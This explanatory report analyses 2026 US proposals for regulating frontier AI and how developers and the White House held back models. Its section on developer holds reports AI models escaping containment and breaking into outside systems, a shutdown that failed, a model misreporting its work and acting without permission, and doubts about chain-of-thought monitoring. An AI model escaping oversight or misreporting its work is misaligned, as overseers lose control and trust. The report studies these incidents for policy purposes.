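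The emergency powers, at least, have some Republican support. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". It is much easier to agree on stopping a model that has already gone wrong than on requiring every developer to get permission before release.

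### The wait before the rules apply

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but call its 18-month delay its biggest problem. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, no state had passed any of the frontier AI laws now in force, and Anthropic was still almost a year from withholding Mythos Preview. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of its rules would start in January 2029 and apply to models that don't exist yet, quite possibly with risks nobody has described.

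The emergency power would cover part of this gap, because the Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the law passed. But somebody would have to notice the danger first, and until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would depend on voluntary tests, company reports and tips, much as officials do today.

The FRONTIER Act's delay could be longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting the first licence. Very large developers would need a verifier only a year after the first licence was granted, so verification would never start if the Under Secretary licensed no one. If the bill passed in July 2027 and the first licence came a year later, verification might not start until July 2029.

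Some of this delay is unavoidable. An agency has to hire specialists, consult the public on its rules and give companies time to comply, and a rushed licensing system would make more mistakes. But Congress could send evaluators into the companies within a few months, using the access CAISI already has under its voluntary agreements, and add binding standards later. This would also help the agency write better standards, because its staff would have seen how the companies work.

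### A gate without a standard

Standards are most urgently needed under MONITOR. When approval is compulsory, an agency without finished standards must either refuse everyone or approve models case by case, which would bring back the improvisation the bill is supposed to end. SAFE has a milder version of this problem, because developers cannot show that their models meet standards until those standards exist.

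Standards would be easier to write for some risks than for others. Testers already measure whether a model can find software flaws or guide laboratory work, though they disagree about how much ability is too much. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement still lack accepted measures. A sensible release requirement would therefore start with hacking and biology, and rely on inspections and emergency orders for the other risks until the tests improved. That would leave a gap in the areas where SAFE is most ambitious, which an arbitrary pass mark would not fix.

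The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by letting verifiers propose their own methods. Competing verifiers might find better tests than a government office would, and the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. But developers could look for the verifier with the easiest tests. The bill requires regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, which would have to be demanding to prevent this.

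### The cost of a wrong refusal

A required review will sometimes block a safe model. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and the reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of safe models and miss 20% of dangerous ones. On average they would refuse 3.8 safe models and 1.6 dangerous ones, so about 70% of refusals would be mistakes. That share is less damning than it sounds, since it results mainly from dangerous models being rare.

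Whether such a gate is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If a wrong refusal delays a model by two months, and each month's delay costs the public $1 billion, wrong refusals would cost $7.6 billion a year. If each dangerous model had a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion catastrophe, stopping 1.6 of them would prevent $16 billion of expected harm, and the gate would be worthwhile. If the chance were 0.1%, the gate would prevent only $1.6 billion of expected harm, less than the cost of the wrong refusals. The break-even chance is a little under 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the real chance that precisely.

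The length of the delay is easier to control. Third Way wants any block on a model to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and wants organisations that defend critical infrastructure to get new models first. If each refusal lasted two weeks instead of two months, the wrong refusals in the example would cost about $1.8 billion a year.

Slow reviews could do more harm than wrong ones. In the earlier example of five models submitted to an agency that could evaluate two a month, OpenAI's rule would allow three to be released untested. A strict approval rule would keep those three off the market, the last for 90 days, even if every model was safe. An approval rule would be tolerable only if Congress funded the reviewers properly, and Third Way wants CAISI to get at least $100 million a year. The July FRONTIER Act authorised no money for its verification system.

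### Who keeps the verifiers honest

Bullock opposed the Great American AI Act draft as written, mainly because it would displace so many state laws. But Bullock still called it the best federal framework proposed until then, partly because a federal agency could write detailed rules for auditors. Without such rules in Illinois, Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Only the possibility of a lawsuit after a disaster would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything.

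Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity there might be no verifiers to hire, because a small firm could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but the immunity also means that a merely careless verifier would pay no damages.

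The bill relies on the licence instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models that the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the failure, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This rule is good because it rewards verifiers for documenting problems, but it is slow, since the evidence that a verifier was too lenient may be a catastrophe. Meanwhile, verifiers would face constant commercial pressure to be lenient. Only about five companies are large enough to need a verifier, so one that lost a client for being strict would lose about a fifth of its possible market. Random assignment, which Anthropic suggested for evaluators, would remove much of this pressure, but the FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its verifier.

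SAFE avoids the problem of developers paying their own testers by using government staff. But the Commerce Department would write the standards, employ the testers and decide whether to block a release, so a company that failed could get an independent opinion only from the courts.

All three bills also depend on the Commerce Department being willing to carry them out. Bullock doubted that it would be, since Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to report an imminent danger, but the Secretary would not have to act on it. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about every emergency order within three days, but would not have to report a decision to do nothing. Bullock still thought the legal powers would be useful if political attitudes changed. Under an approval rule like MONITOR's, a reluctant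 official could not let a model through by ignoring it, but could still approve every model.

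## The case against giving government a veto

Opponents of a government veto worry more about officials blocking safe models than about officials letting dangerous ones through. An official could block a safe model out of excessive caution or to punish a disliked company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, makes this argument against both formal licensing and the informal system that the White House has built since June.

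### Delay, favouritism and secret standards

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for Cato, Londoño (2026) expects any vetting regime to bring "regulatory capture, politicization, and legal uncertainty". An agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration could order extra reviews for companies out of political favour, harming their staff and investors. Londoño thinks the temptation to do this would be especially strong with AI, because people use models to produce speech.

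Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while companies often develop models in months. Delay may also slow later progress because, as an essay in Lawfare argues, new ideas build on old ones. Castro objects to requiring permission at all. He considers models more like publications than medicines, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring approval first.

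In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) doubts that the tests could work. Trials can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a model can behave differently across an almost unlimited range of uses. Lyons thinks a government certificate would give people "a false sense of security".

Supporters of a gate have decent replies to most of these objections. The reviews now under discussion would last weeks rather than years. The June executive order and Hassabis's plan both allow up to 30 days, though an underfunded agency could miss its deadlines. Lyons is right that no test can show a model to be safe in every use, but a test can reveal a specific danger, for instance if a tester gets past the model's safeguards on pathogens in an afternoon. Uncertainty about a model's safety should also make people less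 comfortable with leaving the decision to its developer.

Helen Toner argued in an article carried by Encode AI, an advocacy group, that barriers to release would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts cannot examine. Such barriers would therefore need to come with inspections inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

Londoño calls the informal system "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than the FDA's. The FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined, and companies can challenge its decisions. When the government forced two Anthropic models offline in June, it relied on verbal evidence, and the company had to negotiate privately to bring them back to market.

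This is a strong criticism of the White House, but it supports passing a statute almost as much as it weakens the case for a veto. Londoño ends by asking Congress for clear rules that apply only to significant risks and for constitutional checks on regulators, but does not say whether those rules could include blocking a model. The hearings, deadlines and court review in the FRONTIER Act would supply much of what Londoño finds missing.

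Critics can answer that formal powers tend to grow. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points to China, where a light registration requirement for algorithms became a licensing regime once officials began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. The institute fears that a White House with similar power could extract concessions from developers. But the Chinese registry did not start as a licensing system, so leaving a veto out of the law doesn't guarantee that officials won't acquire one. Independent courts and narrow legal grounds for a veto probably protect companies better.

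### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year before he attacked Amodei's November plan. In October 2025, he said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). By March 2026, he was describing its goal as a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models" (MRC Free Speech America, *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot*, 2026). He allowed that the company might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors.

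In August, Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that the United States would fall behind China. He also considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

The economic argument is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on startups, whatever anyone's motives. Lyons adds that a licence pushes developers towards similar products, which leaves them fewer ways to compete.

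Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Fortune). If only the largest developers needed approval, Anthropic would have to wait while a smaller rival released its model immediately, so the rule would be a poor way for Anthropic to capture the market. But exemptions can fail in practice. Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute whether the revenue thresholds in state laws spare them from extra compliance work.

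In October, Sacks made a more specific complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". That is fair criticism of a computation threshold on its own, but the financial tests in Anthropic's June framework would exclude most startups if the bill included them. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so he and Anthropic may disagree less about the largest developers than their exchanges suggest.

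Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison somewhat understates the risk to competition, because there are only about five frontier developers, and losing one or two potential competitors would matter much more.

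The argument about China got stronger in July, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. An American veto would not stop attackers from getting such a model, but it could still delay the most dangerous abilities whenever an American company reached them first. China is also a poor example of a country without constraints, since its officials already decide which models the Chinese public can use.

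### The missing auditors in Illinois

Trade groups fought the Illinois audit requirement, a much weaker measure than a veto, mainly because they thought nobody was ready to carry it out. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, Bos (2026) wrote for NetChoice that the bill required "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier safety when none existed, and that companies would have to hire auditors who did not exist or risk penalties of up to $3 million.

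The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned of "process for process's sake" in its letter *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, which is first studying whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether a state agency could oversee private verifiers. A representative of TechNet, another trade group, objected in committee that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations", according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

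The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law should encourage people to develop the missing expertise. The audit is also modest, because it checks a developer only against its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI, which will have to pay for these audits, both endorsed the bill.

The trade groups were right that Illinois left the standards vague, but checking whether a company did what it promised doesn't require a major scientific advance. The center worries that many promises are too vague to check, such as a statement that a company "may" seek outside advice. TechNet's complaint about subjective judgements is a stronger objection to a veto, because an evaluator would have to decide how much risk is too much, and a mistake could keep a product off the market.

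### Weights that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), a joint letter against premature restrictions on such models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI.

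The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them at release and modified copies are hard to trace. But attackers increasingly use advanced AI, and the signatories want defenders to have comparable models, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A hospital that runs its own model can keep using it if a supplier goes bankrupt or the government orders the supplier to shut down its service.

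A veto would especially burden developers who release their model weights for download. An agency could act only before release, so a cautious official would demand stronger evidence of safety. Testers would also have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. An agency could therefore block the download of a model that it would approve as an online service.

Amodei has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve, because nobody can revoke or update them. Nvidia answered that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems", as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Both are right, but only Amodei's point concerns what officials can do after a mistake. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that closed models caused some of the most disturbing incidents, but argues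 that any mandatory review should still cover open ones. A reasonable compromise would be to let a developer offer a powerful model online for several months before publishing its weights, so that testers and users could find problems while the developer could still fix them.

### What the critics would do instead

Some opponents want few or no special rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* argues that the real AI problem is government, rather than misbehaving companies or a lack of oversight. Lyons would rely on companies' incentives to police themselves, and on lawsuits when they fail. Sacks told CBS News in September that safety was up to developers and that "this is becoming a panic".

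Others accept rules on disclosure but do not want officials to control releases. John Bailey of AEI earlier favoured starting with mandatory disclosure. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), he also calls for government access to models before release, without "seizing control of releases", and for a national standard for outside audits. He would score risks by severity and attach a predefined action to each level. If the action at the highest level were to stop the model, this would be a veto governed by rules, but Bailey doesn't specify the actions.

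Parts of the nationalist right also support disclosure. In *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous*, Thayer, a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, calls doing nothing "a very risky gamble" and favours targeted rules on transparency and accountability.

Castro's main alternative is to help defenders. He argues that AI made already insecure software easier to exploit, so government should fund CAISI and repair vulnerable systems. This is worth doing whether or not Congress creates a veto. It works best against hacking, where a defender can patch a flaw before an attacker finds it. A country cannot protect its population against a new pathogen nearly as quickly.

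The argument for relying on existing law is less convincing. According to Just Security, the industry tells legislators that general laws already cover AI, then argues in court that those laws were not written for AI. A legislature that wants to rely on lawsuits should at least specify when a developer is liable.

### When a catastrophe costs more than the company

Lyons expects lawsuits to show, case by case, which models and design choices cause real injury. This is a good way to learn about frequent, moderate harms but not about catastrophes, because the first case could be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

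Liability also deters less when a company cannot pay in full, and a simple case shows by how much. Suppose a developer owns $10 billion, and its model has a 2% chance over the next year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is:

2% × $1 trillion = $20 billion

That is twice what the developer owns. The most it can lose in court is $10 billion, so its expected loss is only 2% of that, or $200 million.

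Now suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe. It would save the public $10 billion in expected damage but save the developer only $100 million, so a developer that cared only about profit would not buy it. Under these assumptions, the safeguard would be profitable for the developer only if the developer were worth more than $100 billion.

Liability therefore deters large developers more than small ones. Kahn reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. A company with that much to lose would find the safeguard well worth buying, while smaller developers would have much less reason to buy it. Critics of regulation usually complain of the opposite, that it burdens small companies most. But even a large developer's shares would collapse after a catastrophe, so many victims might still go unpaid. The example also assumes that victims always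 win. If they could prove their case only half the time, the deterrent would be half as strong.

Compulsory insurance would restore some of the missing deterrent and make more money available to victims. If the $10 billion developer had to buy $300 billion of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be $6 billion a year. The safeguard would cut the premium to $3 billion, so the developer would buy the safeguard. An insurer might also send its own inspectors.

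Insurance against AI catastrophes would be hard to find, because insurers have no history of such events from which to set a price, and one flaw could cause losses for many customers at once. If premiums did not reflect each developer's safeguards, insurance could make developers more careless. If the law forbade release without cover, a private insurer could block a model by refusing to provide it, with no duty to publish its reasons. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, in comments published by LawAI (2025), treat insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it.

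Supporters of a gate tend to want liability as well as a veto, and the SAFE AI Act includes both.

### Facts, and the price of each mistake

Some of these disputes are about facts that time or better data could settle. Illinois will find out by 2028 whether competent auditors exist. A few years of reviews would show how long reviews take and whether they lead startups to avoid building frontier models. It will be harder to establish how often officials would abuse a veto, because an official who punishes a company can usually give a safety reason for doing so.

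Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it is safe. Blocking does less expected harm when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one should block a model once the chance that it is dangerous passes 1%. Someone who thinks it is only four times as bad should block it only once the chance passes 20%. If both put the chance at 10% based on the evidence, the first would block the model and the second would release it.

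Sexton puts a high value on *H* because a biological attack is irreversible. Cato's critics of vetting put a high value on *C*, in which they include the damage from giving politicians power over the industry as well as lost sales and products. Published reasons, short stops and quick appeals would reduce *C*. If they cut it by four-fifths, the second person would consider a wrong release 20 times as bad as a wrong stop and would block the model at a probability of about 5%.

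## How developers have used their own power to hold back

The case for letting developers make release decisions depends on whether they will stop when something looks wrong. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a powerful model from general release, and OpenAI twice paused part of its research and cancelled a launch.

| Company and month | What it found | What it held back | For how long | When the public heard |
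|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking | General release | No end date | When Anthropic announced the model |
| OpenAI, August | Models had escaped a test environment, and the coming Astra model might be able to attack well-protected systems | Some training, and Astra's release | Two weeks for the main training pause, longer for the largest run | 7 August (Astra) and 18 August (training) |
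| OpenAI, September | A research model had reached the internet from an environment meant to be offline | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | About five days into the pause |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor and overstepped its instructions more | A release planned for October | Cancelled, with no new date | 28 September, after a newspaper report |

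The companies made these four decisions themselves, but the administration had asked for the staggered June launch of GPT-5.6, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

### What it took to stop

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. It did not plan to sell the model more widely, but hoped to release similar ones once it had better safeguards. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a developer will give up sales to protect outsiders, because the main danger was to other people's software and many customers would have paid for the model.

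OpenAI's August pause followed two warnings. In July, during a test of hacking skills, its models escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then early tests of Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, suggested that it might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI first gave this news to Axios, which reported it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

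Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed more in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules. The announcement does not identify who ordered the pause.

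OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach the highest level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra in none.

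Those are large improvements, but about one trick in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the rest. OpenAI used its own framework to judge whether that was safe enough, alongside the voluntary federal review, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI began selling Astra in stages on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first and paying customers within days, while only a small group of trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities. Sales began 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning, but the actual delay could be longer or shorter, depending on when the company had originally planned to release the model.

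The second pause showed that a company can struggle to stop a model even after deciding to. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run instead.

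Eight days after that escape, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

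OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company also had a commercial reason to cancel, because few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Mythos Preview of how a developer would treat a model that customers want but that endangers everyone else.

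### Who can overrule the safety staff

OpenAI's main internal rules are in its Preparedness Framework, last rewritten in April 2025. It sets two levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", it must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

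- find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. An executive could therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking the framework. The committee is a better check than it would be at most companies, because it is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. But the public would not necessarily find out if the committee objected.

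After the summer's incidents, OpenAI added reviews at earlier stages of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The most detailed outside account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞.

1. During research, OpenAI trains the model without internet access and monitors all its output. Staff can use a central control to stop that output within 35 seconds, which should prevent a repeat of September's failed shutdown.
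2. Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, it has to pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it. At this stage it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so a badly behaved model could do real damage before any release.
3. Before the public gets access, OpenAI tests it more widely. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

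A safety review between stages covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions. It also settles internal disputes over whether to publish an incident, so the group that advises on a release can also decide what outsiders learn about the model's failures.

Altman has said that OpenAI already writes safety cases before major training runs, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls full safety cases, with the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A less rigorous document can still be useful, because staff have to write down why they think a run is safe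 before they know how it will turn out.

All these reviews also depend on reliable monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

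Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive can therefore weigh safety staff's advice against the company's other interests, much as OpenAI's leadership can.

The policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies whether Anthropic has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended filing for its planned share sale on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, so meeting the threshold clearly does not block a release. The threshold works more as a warning, and Anthropic decides how to respond.

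### Who can rewrite the rules

Both companies can change their policies. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors and has no financial stake in the company. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it stopped promising to do so regardless of what rivals did, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

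OpenAI had already said that it may loosen its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and would do so while a competitor was taking its customers.

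According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, those who can propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's separate document on its legal duties, include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. California's rule on publishing such changes lets outsiders object but not force OpenAI to keep the old version.

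Companies also use this freedom to make their rules stricter. After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and tests it had not covered before, and estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A law that set a minimum would have allowed these improvements, which would have been harder to make if the law had fixed the company's old framework in place.

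### The stops nobody can count

This record amounts to more than public relations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. The company delayed valuable research, and in September, shortly before launch, it abandoned a model more capable than its predecessors.

But we don't know how many alarming findings there were in total, so the four known cases of a developer holding back could be four out of five or four out of forty. To tell, outsiders would need to know how often safety staff advised a company to wait and how often its leaders went ahead anyway. OpenAI could publish those two numbers without revealing anything about how its models work. Until a developer does, the public will mainly see the cases that a company chose to announce or a newspaper uncovered.

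All four cases also come from two companies, and a danger that several developers can create depends on the least cautious of them. Suppose five developers each train a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases its model (1 − 0.9^5). Real companies watch each other, which could spread caution but could also lead to more releases, particularly when their policies allow them to respond to a rival's weaker safeguards.

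Developers also have financial reasons not to hold back. Both companies were preparing to go public when OpenAI paused in August, according to Axios, and prospective investors want to see new products. OpenAI later said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported.

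OpenAI seems to have recovered from cancelling one model, though. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and on 17 November Epoch AI reported that it roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Epoch had measured until then. OpenAI had caught up within 50 days of dropping GPT-6.1. A developer with less money, or one facing a year-long pause, might not recover so easily.

### Whether rivals may agree to wait

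Developers could lose less by waiting together than by waiting alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining "collective action among frontier labs" with government measures. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by several companies to delay their products looks a lot like a promise to restrict supply.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). TechSpot linked the suit to the fact that OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

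The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something. A company may lawfully pause on its own, as OpenAI did in August and September, and competitors may generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all. Several chief executives have said publicly that slower development would be safer, but that is weak evidence of an agreement, particularly since their companies kept releasing models.

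An actual pact between developers to delay their models would be riskier under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers would face a similar objection, even if their safety concerns were sincere. Sharing test methods or warning each other about attacks would be less risky, because neither requires developers to limit what they sell.

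Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies talk about safety, but it would not make a reluctant company join a pause or stay in one. A law requiring every developer to wait would do so, without the companies having to agree among themselves.

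## How the White House intervened without a statute

Congress has not passed a law that makes developers wait before releasing a model, but the White House intervened without one in 2026. It forced two of Anthropic's models offline, asked OpenAI to stagger a launch, and got six companies to promise outside audits. Officials acted quickly, and they can change course more easily than a regulator bound by a statute. But developers cannot look up what would get their next model stopped or whose permission they need.

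### An order that disclaimed licensing

On his first day in office, President Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, in early May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Models like Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws quickly and precisely, had sped up the change. The White House also reportedly objected to letting more organisations use Mythos Preview. No statute gave it a say in that decision, so Anthropic could decide how much weight to give the objection.

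The first formal step was the executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it is about defending computer systems. For example, it set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 deals with new models, and gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary process with three stages:

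1. A developer asks whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order sets out no next step if the tests go badly. It also specifies that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

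That disclaimer protects developers less than it appears to. It limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue an official for ignoring the disclaimer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers.

### The directive against Fable 5

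Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a model for the public, and Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system underneath it. Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that it believed could expose Fable's hacking abilities. According to Axios, Amazon went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already involved with Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Sources told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

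The directive arrived on 12 June in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

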